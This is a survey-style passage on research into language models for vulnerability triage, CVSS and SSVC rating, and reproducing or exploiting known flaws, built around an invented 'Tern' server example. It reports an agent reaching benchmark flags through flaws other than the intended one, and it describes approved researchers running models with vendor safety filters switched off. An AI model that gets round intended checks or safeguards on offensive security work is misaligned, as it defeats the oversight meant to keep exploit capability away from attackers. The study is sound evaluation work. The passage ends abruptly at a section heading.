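# Studies of language models for vulnerability triage, exploit drafting and reverse engineering

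## The three tasks and how studies test them

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. Since 2022, researchers have tested these models on three kinds of security work. Triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and how soon it must be fixed. Exploit drafting means writing a program that uses a flaw to do something forbidden, such as running an attacker's code on someone else's machine. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Defenders and attackers both need these skills, which take years to learn.

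### One flaw, from catalogue entry to attack

Tern, an invented example, is a server program that offices use to turn uploaded documents into previews. It reserves memory according to a length written inside the document without checking it against the document's real length, so a document that understates its length makes Tern write past the end of the reserved memory. A researcher notices the flaw and tells the maker, who publishes a fix. The fix is accompanied by a CVE entry, an identifier and short description in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

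A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it. Once it is public, it is an n-day (many authors write "one-day"), and it remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it, and it is how long an attacker who starts from the CVE entry has to exploit the flaw.

An office that runs Tern also runs hundreds of other programs, and someone there has to do the triage. The entry usually comes with a CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 computed by a standard formula from the flaw's properties, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need an account first. The published score covers the flaw in general, so the staff must find out for themselves whether their office has put Tern on the open internet.

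Somebody then builds a document that makes Tern crash. This is a proof of concept (PoC), which shows that the flaw exists but gives an attacker little beyond the crash. An exploit takes much more work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a progression through primitives, which are partial powers such as reading memory at a chosen address. The exploit writer combines these until the target runs code of the writer's choosing. Built-in defences, called mitigations, make this harder. A common one places the program's memory at random addresses so that nobody can predict where anything is. Exploit scaffolding is draft code that a person or an agent must still complete and test. It can save an expert time even when it is useless to a beginner.

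Reverse engineering can be needed at more than one point on this path. If Tern's maker sells only the binary, the program in machine code, the researcher looking for the flaw must reverse engineer it, and so must anyone comparing the old version with the fixed one. A decompiler reconstructs source-like code from the binary, but Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022) note in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* that understanding the result still takes considerable human insight.

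The attacker must first discover that the office runs an unpatched Tern. If the exploit then works, the attacker controls one process on one preview server, and must still move to other machines unnoticed to reach the payroll records. An attack like this, in which several linked steps must all succeed, is called a multi-stage campaign. Researchers rehearse such campaigns on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

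### Four forms of test

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The model answers true/false or multiple-choice items, and a script compares the answers with a key. Studies can check a model's rating of a CVE entry the same way, against the published score. But knowing about attacks is very different from carrying one out, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that question sets alone may not reflect what a capable attacker can do.

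Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles come from hacking contests. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or test server, hide a secret string (the flag) behind it, and award points to whoever submits the string. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes contests ranging in difficulty from picoCTF, which is for schools, through university contests such as CSAW, to DEF CON, which is for experts. Two widely used benchmarks reuse 100 picoCTF puzzles and 200 from CSAW.

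Reusing existing exercises is a problem because people publish solutions. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, point out that a solve rate does not show whether an agent analysed the binary or recalled a published solution, so they also score how far the agent gets through eight stages of the work. Jin, Fu and Li (2025), in *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, took five teaching exercises in software security and renamed every variable and function. Some models appeared to solve two of the original exercises, but none solved any of the renamed ones. The models may have memorised the originals or may depend on meaningful names, and the experiment does not show which. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by commissioning 17 new puzzles.

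A container is a sealed software package that holds a program and everything it needs to run, so every model is tested on the same target in the same state. Researchers can put a real vulnerable program in it instead of a puzzle. Wang and colleagues built 898 such tasks from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to achieve code execution. It succeeds if it retrieves a flag that can be reached only with privileges it isn't supposed to have.

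Capturing a flag does not prove that a model exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 of those runs it used a flaw other than the one supplied. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second agent read the record of each run and decide whether the intended flaw was involved. On 58 runs that human reviewers had also labelled, one judge agent agreed with the humans every time and another agreed 56 times.

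Studies with human participants supply a baseline. In Tang and colleagues' 24-hour contest, 41 of the 95 entrants joined the study and worked with an AI assistant, while autonomous agents attempted the same puzzles. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, for $96.32 in model fees. This is limited evidence of how agents compare with experienced hackers, because 34 of the 41 people studied were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. Recruiting experts is expensive, which may be why *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reused the write-ups and activity logs of an earlier study with 48 participants. It gave nine models the two binaries from that study.

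### Prompts, agents and the "single-model" label

In the simplest set-up, the model receives one prompt and gives one answer. Pearce and colleagues asked each question in isolation this way. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) used the same set-up for 40 CTF puzzles, which suit it much less well because the model had to give the flag without trying anything first.

An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and sets its budget. The model plans a step, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits a correct flag or runs out of turns or money. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. When Tang and colleagues combined four harnesses with three of Anthropic's Claude models, results varied sharply between harnesses, except with the weaker models, which did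 about equally badly in every harness. Doria and colleagues control for this by giving all nine models an identical set of 61 tools. Wang and colleagues instead pair each model with its recommended harness, usually the maker's own, so a difference between two of their results may come from either the model or the harness.

A single-model study here means one that measures what one model in one harness does on a bounded task. The label is less clear when several agents run on the same model. One copy may plan while others write code and look for mistakes, so the outcome depends on how someone divided the work, even though the results name only one model. In Jin and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o is one of the five models under test, but it also drives the test, reading each attempt and writing an improved instruction for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4o's score therefore reflects its performance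 with another copy guiding it, and a user who asks once should expect weaker results. A model that only grades finished work doesn't have this effect, since it cannot improve the answer, although it can still misjudge it.

### How self-contained is a task?

A self-contained task comes with its target and materials, its result can be checked at once, and no opponent resists. Few tests meet every part of that description to the same degree. Five questions help to place them:

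1. Is the target supplied, or must the attacker find it?
2. Is the flaw supplied?
3. Does success depend on one program only?
4. Can someone check the result at once?
5. Does anyone resist?

| Task | Target supplied | Flaw supplied | One program only | Checked at once | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quiz (Pearce and colleagues) | Yes | None involved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Live CTF (Tang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, by flag | No |
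| Exploit tasks in containers (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Flag at once, judge later | Mitigations, if switched on; no defender |
| Attack on the office that runs Tern | No | Perhaps, from the CVE entry | No | Often not | Yes |

Self-contained tasks can still be hard. The strongest agent completed only 157 of the 898 container tasks, even though these provide more than the live contest does. Self-contained tasks also leave out the work between programs. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model tested under Meta's safety framework, calls its question sets and CTF puzzles useful proxies but adds that many real tasks depend on combining different tools with memory and planning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) agrees that single puzzles isolate single skills, but suggests that a well-chosen series could imitate a chain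 of attacks. Such a series might address the limits of testing one program at a time, but it would still have no defender to notice the intrusion and disconnect the server.

Studies can also underestimate a model's ability. *Toward Risk Thresholds* notes that evaluations usually establish only a lower bound on ability. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, so more attempts or more time might have raised the count.

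### Results with the safeguards off

Companies that sell access to models train them to refuse some requests and add filters that block others. These safeguards are separate from mitigations, which protect the target program. The headline counts in Wang and colleagues come from runs with the target's mitigations disabled and, for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the filters turned off. Both companies run programmes that lift the filters for approved security researchers. The models could still refuse because of their training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks.

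With OpenAI's default filters off, GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits. When the researchers turned the filters back on, the filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent had used a single tool, and the other runs never got beyond reconnaissance. The 120 exploits therefore show what the model is capable of, but an ordinary customer, who has the filters on, would have obtained none in this experiment.

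That zero covers one company's filters, at one time, with the default prompt. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need not have a company's filter. Filters also block legitimate work. Tang and colleagues studied a contest that required participants to break into systems, and several contestants named safety refusals as the most frustrating part of using the assistant.

### Before and after language models

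Automatic exploit generation predates these studies. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, treated it as a search for an input x such that φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe, where P is a program, P′ is its patched version and φ is a rule that labels each run safe or unsafe. Patches often add a missing check, so an input that fails the new check will probably harm the old version, and a constraint solver can look for one. They found such inputs for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. Four of the five at first only crashed or froze the target, which would make them PoCs in the terms used above, and Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the method automated only the quickest of five steps. The objection is fair about the effort involved, though Brumley and colleagues did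 report taking control in three of the five cases by launching the attack repeatedly. A first end-to-end system followed in 2011. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later held a contest for fully automated systems. More than 100 teams started, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* overview, and seven systems reached the final in August 2016, where they attacked and patched unfamiliar software over 96 rounds, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Unlike the tests in the table, the contest included opponents that defended themselves. DARPA (2016) announced Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, as the winner, and the organisers of DEF CON invited it to play against people. It came last, though it led some of the human teams for short stretches.

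Research on language models in this field began in February 2022 with Pearce and colleagues' quiz on reverse engineering. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) place it among the earliest such studies in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, and by July 2026 they had collected 48 peer-reviewed papers on that task alone. Work on exploiting one-day flaws from their CVE descriptions followed in 2024. In 2025, no model that Jin and colleagues tested could exploit their renamed teaching exercises, although GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt. In 2026, Wang and colleagues' agents exploited the Linux kernel. The models had improved, but some of the gain probably comes from the harness, because Jin and colleagues exchanged prompts and replies with the models, while Wang and colleagues' agents could run their code against the target and try again.

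## Rating CVEs and sorting real flaws from false ones

### What a triage analyst reads and decides

When the CVE entry for Tern arrives, the office's analyst has a one-paragraph description, perhaps a severity score, a link to the maker's advisory, and whatever the office knows about its own machines. The analyst must decide whether the flaw is real and present in the version the office runs, how much an attacker could do with it, and whether to drop other work to install the fix. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, makes similar decisions about alerts. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025), its staff judge each alert's validity, severity and likely impact, partly from how important the affected machine is.

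Analysts have far too many CVE entries to read closely. The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff used to add a severity score and other details to nearly every CVE. According to NIST (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up even in a record year when they processed nearly 42,000 entries. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has handled priority entries first and listed the rest without adding details. It has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter has already provided one. Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) explain in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* that priority entries cover flaws listed in a US government catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. For other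 entries, analysts may now have to rely on the submitter's rating or produce their own.

### How CVSS turns eight answers into a score

A CVSS 3.1 rating starts with eight answers about the flaw, together called the vector. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives a numerical weight to seven of them. (FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, owns the standard.)

| Property | Possible answers and weights |
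|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed (no weight) |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability impact (C, I, A) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 for each |

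Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it does not, the calculation is:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If scope changes, Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the cap. A flaw with no impact scores 0 in either case.

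Suppose anyone on the internet can upload a document to Tern without an account, the attack works reliably without anyone else's help, and it gives full control of the preview server. All three impacts are high, so ISS = 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and Impact = 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Impact and Exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

If the rater wrongly believes that the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.62, Exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score falls to 8.8. Scores from 9.0 are critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, so one wrong answer out of eight moves the flaw down a tier. An office that patches critical flaws this week and high ones this month would leave Tern exposed for weeks longer.

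The formula is in a sense arbitrary, because the maintainers first sorted some real flaws into severity levels by judgement and then fitted an equation to the result. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, checked the fit by asking 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 vectors that cover 90% of published flaws. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Misreading the privileges required changes the score by a full point, so for anyone automating the process, wrong answers about a flaw matter much more than the formula's imprecision.

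### Severity is not urgency

The base score does not account for an organisation's own systems. FIRST provides a separate group of environmental metrics for these, but someone at the organisation has to fill them in. The base score also includes no estimate of whether anyone will attack.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Its statistical model uses more than 1,000 data points, including social media activity and the appearance of new attack tools. Attackers exploit only about 2% to 7% of known flaws, according to *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), so an office that patches by CVSS alone spends much of its time on flaws nobody will use. Analysts can also check catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities, such as the one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security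 Agency (CISA). A flaw's presence in a catalogue is a strong reason to hurry, but its absence is weak evidence of safety, since somebody has to notice an attack before the flaw can be listed.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, produces an instruction in place of a number. The analyst makes four decisions:

- Exploitation: is there no sign of it, a public proof of concept, or active use by attackers?
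- Automatable: could an attacker reliably automate the steps up to and including the exploit?
- Technical impact: would the attacker gain partial or total control?
- Mission and wellbeing: would the harm to the organisation's work and to people's health and safety be low, medium or high?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for supervisors and a faster fix, and "Act" calls for senior leaders and a fix as soon as possible. A flaw that attackers are already using to take total control of machines would probably end in "Act" at a power station but might not at a leisure centre. The drawback is that a person has to make the decisions for every entry, work that Al Haddad and colleagues tried to hand to language models.

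### Four models make SSVC decisions

Al Haddad and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. All four are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers left out premium models such as GPT-4o because of the cost. They sampled 384 CVEs for which CISA's Vulnrichment dataset had reference answers on exploitation, automation and technical impact. The dataset has no answers on mission and wellbeing, which depend on the organization, so the researchers invented three employers: a country's only electricity generator (high), a supermarket chain (medium) and a small-town leisure centre (low).

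The study tested twelve prompting techniques. Some gave a bare instruction, some added worked examples, and others told the model to adopt a role or to criticise its own first answer. Every combination of CVE, prompt, employer and model ran three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. The models made only the four decisions and could answer "unknown". Ordinary code then applied the decision tree, so an analyst can trace a bad outcome to the decision that caused it.

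The researchers scored each decision with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. A perfect score is 1. These are the best results each model reached with any of the 12 prompts:

| Model | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Mission and wellbeing |
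|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

Even these figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because they use whichever prompt scored best on the same 384 CVEs. An analyst would have to choose a prompt in advance, and the choice can greatly affect the score. GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 on exploitation with a bare instruction and 0.63 with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. But the same examples lowered its score on technical impact from 0.58 to 0.46, so no single prompt was best for every part of the task.

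Exploitation was the easiest decision for Gemini and DeepSeek, probably because the prompts included the CVE's recorded exploit status. A model could often find that answer in the text, but it usually had to infer whether an attack could be automated.

The outcomes were worse than the separate decisions, since one mistake can send the tree down the wrong branch. As shares of each model's 41,472 answers, they break down like this:

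| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

All four models erred towards too much urgency. The reference outcome is "Track" in 78.7% of cases, so a rule that always answers "Track" would beat the best model by 25 percentage points. That rule would miss every emergency, but a model that marks most flaws as emergencies doesn't help much either, because the analyst still has to read them all. Gemini was the most accurate model but also the most likely to understate a flaw's urgency, which is rarer and more dangerous than overstating it.

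Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.10 in the electricity scenario, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek did better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, where its agreement counted as "fair".

### The facts that no CVE entry contains

The reference answers differ widely across the three employers, but the models' answers barely changed. "Track" is the reference answer for 96.1% of cases at the leisure centre and 48.2% at the electricity company. Gemini chose "Track" for 64.7% of cases at the leisure centre and 59.6% at the electricity company. Claude recommended "Act" in 62.4% of cases at the leisure centre, where "Act" is never the reference answer, and in 61.8% at the electricity company.

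The models made little use of the organisation's description. The descriptions were only a sentence long, though, and stronger models might do better. A real analyst would want to know whether Tern is behind a login page, what else the preview server can reach and how long the office can manage without previews. A model could use an inventory of the office's machines, but the experiment does not test that. Analysts may also not want to send details of their own weak points to an outside company's model, as Al Haddad and colleagues point out.

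### Predicting scores and weakness classes from a description

Most studies ignore the organisation and test whether a model can predict the published rating, which is much easier to check. CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark for threat-intelligence work, included two such tasks. In one, the model predicts the CVSS vector from a CVE's description. In the other, it names the weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of programming mistake. Tern's flaw, for example, would belong under CWE-787, writing outside the bounds of reserved memory. The class gives the staff an idea of what fix to expect and which other programs may have the same problem.

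Dixit and colleagues ran a much larger test of both tasks. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model with 3.8 billion parameters, on CVEs from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 36,325 CVEs from 2024. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, took two and a half hours on a single Apple chip. For comparison, they trained a simple statistical classifier that counts words and short phrases in the description.

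The fine-tuned model identified the right severity tier for 69.9% of the CVEs and the right weakness class for 70.9%. It got all eight CVSS answers right for 48.8%. The word-counting classifier scored 67.1%, 67.2% and 44.1%, so the language model was slightly better on all three. CVE descriptions follow stock formulas, and a phrase such as "SQL injection" is enough for either method to identify the weakness class.

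Without fine-tuning, Phi-3.5-mini performed very poorly. On a sample of 2,000 CVEs, it chose the right tier for 20.8% and labelled 62.4% critical, when the true share was 13.3%. The score it wrote down matched the score implied by its own eight answers in only 3.4% of cases. Computing the tier from those answers instead raised accuracy to 43.5%, although the computed scores were further from the official ones on average. Larger models do better from a prompt alone, but the advantage of training on labelled examples seems to hold for them too. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which GPT-4o, given 24 examples, missed the official score by an average of 0.61 points, while the best trained classifier missed it by 0.55.

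Privileges required was the hardest of the eight properties. The fine-tuned model got it right for 78.8% of CVEs, against more than 90% for attack vector, attack complexity, user interaction and scope. When the model got only one property wrong, it was privileges required 38% of the time. Dixit and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-0003. NIST's analysts apparently took the words "administrative service" to mean that an attacker needs high privileges, and scored the flaw 7.2. The description also mentions a "malicious user", and the model predicted that no privileges were needed, which raised the score to 9.8. For CVE-2024-0008, the analysts decided that the attack required a user to do something, and scored it 8.8. The description mentions no user, and the model's score was again 9.8.

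Both mistakes raise the score, and the model generally erred in that direction. The fine-tuned model rated 7,568 flaws critical where the official ratings had 4,800, and fewer than half of its critical labels were right. It recognised only 11.4% of the low-severity flaws. When a description leaves out the conditions that make a flaw harder to exploit, the model seems to give it the typical score for that type of weakness. The effect is clearer in short descriptions. The model rated severity correctly for 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions and about 74% of the longer half. Dixit and colleagues advise checking any predicted score of 9.8 before moving the flaw to the front of the queue.

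An analyst might want to rate a flaw before it has a CVE entry, when it has only been reported in a public issue tracker. Ma and colleagues collected 5,581 such reports and matched them with the scores that NIST's analysts published an average of 38 days later. A classifier trained on official descriptions was off by 0.89 points on such descriptions and by 1.31 on the raw reports, which include irrelevant text and omit details. Their own system first removes sentences unrelated to security. A large language model then answers the questions about how an attack works, because the evidence for those tends to be scattered and implicit, and a small trained classifier handles scope and the three kinds of impact. This reduced the average error to 0.72 points on 851 held-out reports. An error of that size could still put a flaw in the wrong severity tier, so the scores are useful for a rough early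 ordering but not for placing flaws near a tier boundary.

### Disputed labels and remembered answers

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with an earlier human judgement. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that NIST's analysts disagree with each other about the right vector, that different organisations score the same flaw differently and that labels change after publication. A human might defend some of the answers counted as the model's mistakes. For CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA driver, the official weakness class is an out-of-bounds read. The description mentions unauthorised access to files and a limited disclosure of information, but not an out-of-bounds read, and the model chose "exposure of sensitive information". The analysts may also have read NVIDIA's advisory, which was not part of the model's input.

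So 100% agreement with the official ratings is not a realistic target, and nobody knows exactly what a realistic one would be. If a model disagrees with the official rating about as often as a second analyst would, these labels can't be used to measure much further improvement. None of these experiments had a second analyst rate the same sample, which would have been the obvious way to set a target.

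Memorization, on the other hand, can inflate the scores, because published ratings are on the open web. Many CVE descriptions are also near copies of one another, so splitting the data at random puts near-duplicates of training examples in the test set. Dixit and colleagues split by year for this reason. They mention VLAI, an earlier classifier with a reported severity accuracy of more than 82%, but its training data included CVEs from 2024 and its data was split at random. It's therefore impossible to say how much of the 12-point difference reflects a better model.

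Splitting by year controls only the data that researchers themselves train a model on. They don't know what a commercial model's maker trained it on, so the clean solution is to test on CVEs published after the model's release. Al Haddad and colleagues didn't have that safeguard for DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025, after CISA had published many of the reference answers. Judging by R1's scores, it did not benefit much from any exposure to those answers.

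### Is the flaw real?

So far, this report has assumed that the flaw exists, but many of the flaws reported to a software maker may not be real. Static analysers, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it, produce long lists of warnings. An analyser might flag the line where Tern copies a document into memory, but the warning is false if some other function has already compared the two lengths. To find out, a developer has to follow the data from the upload page to the flagged line and look at every check on the way.

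Language models make characteristic mistakes when sorting real flaws from false ones, although their ability to read and explain code seems to suit them to the task. Al Haddad and colleagues review several earlier studies that show this. In one, models looking for SQL injection (smuggling database commands into an input field) raised more false alarms than commercial scanners, often because they failed to recognise that the program had already cleaned the input. In another, models misjudged whether a missing check was a vulnerability.

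Newer models can often tell vulnerable code from fixed code when they see both. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 models two versions of the same function, from before and after a security fix, and asked which they preferred. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 500 functions in C or C++ and 500 in Java, scores ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large to 0.88 for GLM-5. Asking explicitly for the more secure version raised scores a little on average. Kimi K2.5 reached 0.89 with that prompt, but Codestral got worse.

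Validating a warning is harder than telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version, because the developer has only one version, and it may have no flaw. Fixes also tend to add a check. In the example that Damie and colleagues print, the safe version differs only by a null pointer check. A model could do quite well at the comparison by always choosing the version with more checks as the safe one, but that wouldn't help it judge a single function.

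Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, tested models on the harder task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. Their best F1 score was 0.93, from a small version of DeepSeek R1 that they had fine-tuned. The fine-tuning examples included the programmers' notes on each code change, which may give hints, so the score could be too high. The larger problem is that they balanced the data by discarding harmless functions until the two classes were even. The original collection has 253,096 harmless functions and 11,823 vulnerable ones, about 21 to 1.

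Suppose a detector has 93% precision and recall on data split evenly between vulnerable and harmless functions, which means it raises a false alarm on 7% of the harmless ones. If harmless functions instead outnumber vulnerable ones by about 21 to 1, every 100 vulnerable functions come with about 2,140 harmless ones. The detector flags 93 of the vulnerable functions and 150 of the harmless ones, so its precision falls to 38%. The imbalance in real code is usually even greater, and a developer who finds that most of the warnings are false will stop reading them.

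Ma and colleagues tested a filter on bug reports instead of code, with a realistic imbalance of 38 ordinary reports to each genuine vulnerability report. The filter had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.98, so it missed almost no vulnerability reports and let through only about one ordinary report in 2,000. This result is excellent, but it depends on labels that can be wrong. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier study found 749 security reports mislabeled as ordinary in five public collections of bug reports, and that correcting the labels changed how well prediction models appeared to perform.

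The filter's task is also fairly easy. People who report an ordinary bug aren't trying to pass it off as a vulnerability, so the wording is a good clue to which kind of report it is. A filter that uses only the text can identify reports about security, but it can't verify that they are true.

Curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, is installed on billions of devices and maintained by a small team. For years the project paid rewards for security reports. From early 2024 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained publicly about false reports that people had produced with language models. The reports were well written and used the right vocabulary, but they described flaws that didn't exist, sometimes in functions that didn't exist either. Somebody had to check them against the code, which took longer than dismissing a crude fake, and follow-up questions brought more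 machine-written text. The project ended its rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive for such reports.

Curl has also benefited from AI. In autumn 2025 a researcher sent the team a long list of problems he had found with AI-assisted code analysers. The list, which Stenberg praised, led to dozens of corrections, mostly of ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. The difference from earlier reports seems to lie less in the models than in who checked the output before sending it. The earlier reporters had left the checking to the maintainers, for whom a working proof of concept is the most useful attachment to any report.

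## Reproducing a known vulnerability from its public record

Many CVE entries come without a working proof of concept (PoC). *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which nearly half of published flaws had no PoC or had one that outsiders could not get to work. Tern's maker needs a PoC to check that the fix works and that later versions don't bring the flaw back. An office can use one to test whether its own copy is vulnerable, and an attacker can build an exploit from one. If nobody has published a PoC, someone has to rebuild it from the public record, and since 2024 researchers have tested whether language models can do this.

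### From the public record to a crash

For Tern, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Read the CVE entry, the maker's advisory and, if the source code is public, the fix itself.
2. Obtain a version that still has the flaw, usually the last one before the fix.
3. Rebuild the environment that this version runs in, with the right operating system, libraries and settings.
4. Make a document that triggers the flaw.
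5. Give the same document to the fixed version and confirm that nothing happens.

The comparison with the fixed version matters because a malformed document might crash Tern for some unrelated reason.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) illustrates the process with a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library. The CVE entry covers every version before 0.5.0, so the paper's system downloads 0.4.4. The advisory happens to include a proof of concept, and the fix shows where the mistake was, so there is little left to work out.

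Other records are much less helpful. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) found significant inconsistencies in CVE descriptions. They also couldn't reproduce some flaws because these needed physical hardware that a container can't imitate. Ullah and colleagues found that one project's own instructions gave the wrong location for a settings file that the program needed to start properly. They also cite earlier work in which 43 people spent 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux software, or nearly ten hours per flaw.

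### GPT-4 and fifteen one-day flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 15 flaws in open-source software, most of them in web applications. Fourteen came from CVE entries and one from an academic paper. A 91-line harness gave the model a web browser, a terminal, web search and a way to run code, along with the CVE description. The researchers checked by hand whether each attack had worked.

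GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts, the 87% reported in the paper's abstract. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. The other nine models and two widely used security scanners exploited none of the flaws, although the scanners could not run on several of the targets. One of GPT-4's two failures was on a site whose menus it could not navigate. In the other, the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt was in English, which may have caused the failure.

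When Fang and colleagues withheld the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%). It correctly identified five, so finding the flaw was not the only difficulty. The description probably also helps with building the attack, for example by naming the faulty page or the kind of input it mishandles. Although the task was harder without the description, the agent took fewer actions on average (21.3, compared with 24.3 with it). Fang and colleagues suspect that the model was running out of space in its context window for the long web pages it had to read.

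Fifteen flaws is a very small sample. One more failure would have lowered the headline figure by almost 7 percentage points, and even if the sample were random, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 62% to 96%. It was not random. The researchers had to leave out closed-source software, and they also excluded every flaw they could not reproduce themselves, because the agent needs a working target.

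GPT-4 might also have had access to someone else's exploit. Its training data ended in November 2023, and it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after that, so memory can't explain most of the result. But the agent could search the web during the attack, and by then people may have published advisories or write-ups with working examples. Running the same test without web access would have shown whether the agent relied on them.

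An attacker can search the web too, so a copied exploit counts as much as an original one in testing whether an agent can attack an unpatched machine. But the 87% could be far too high as a measure of whether a model can work out an attack from a paragraph of description.

### Larger tests and lower scores

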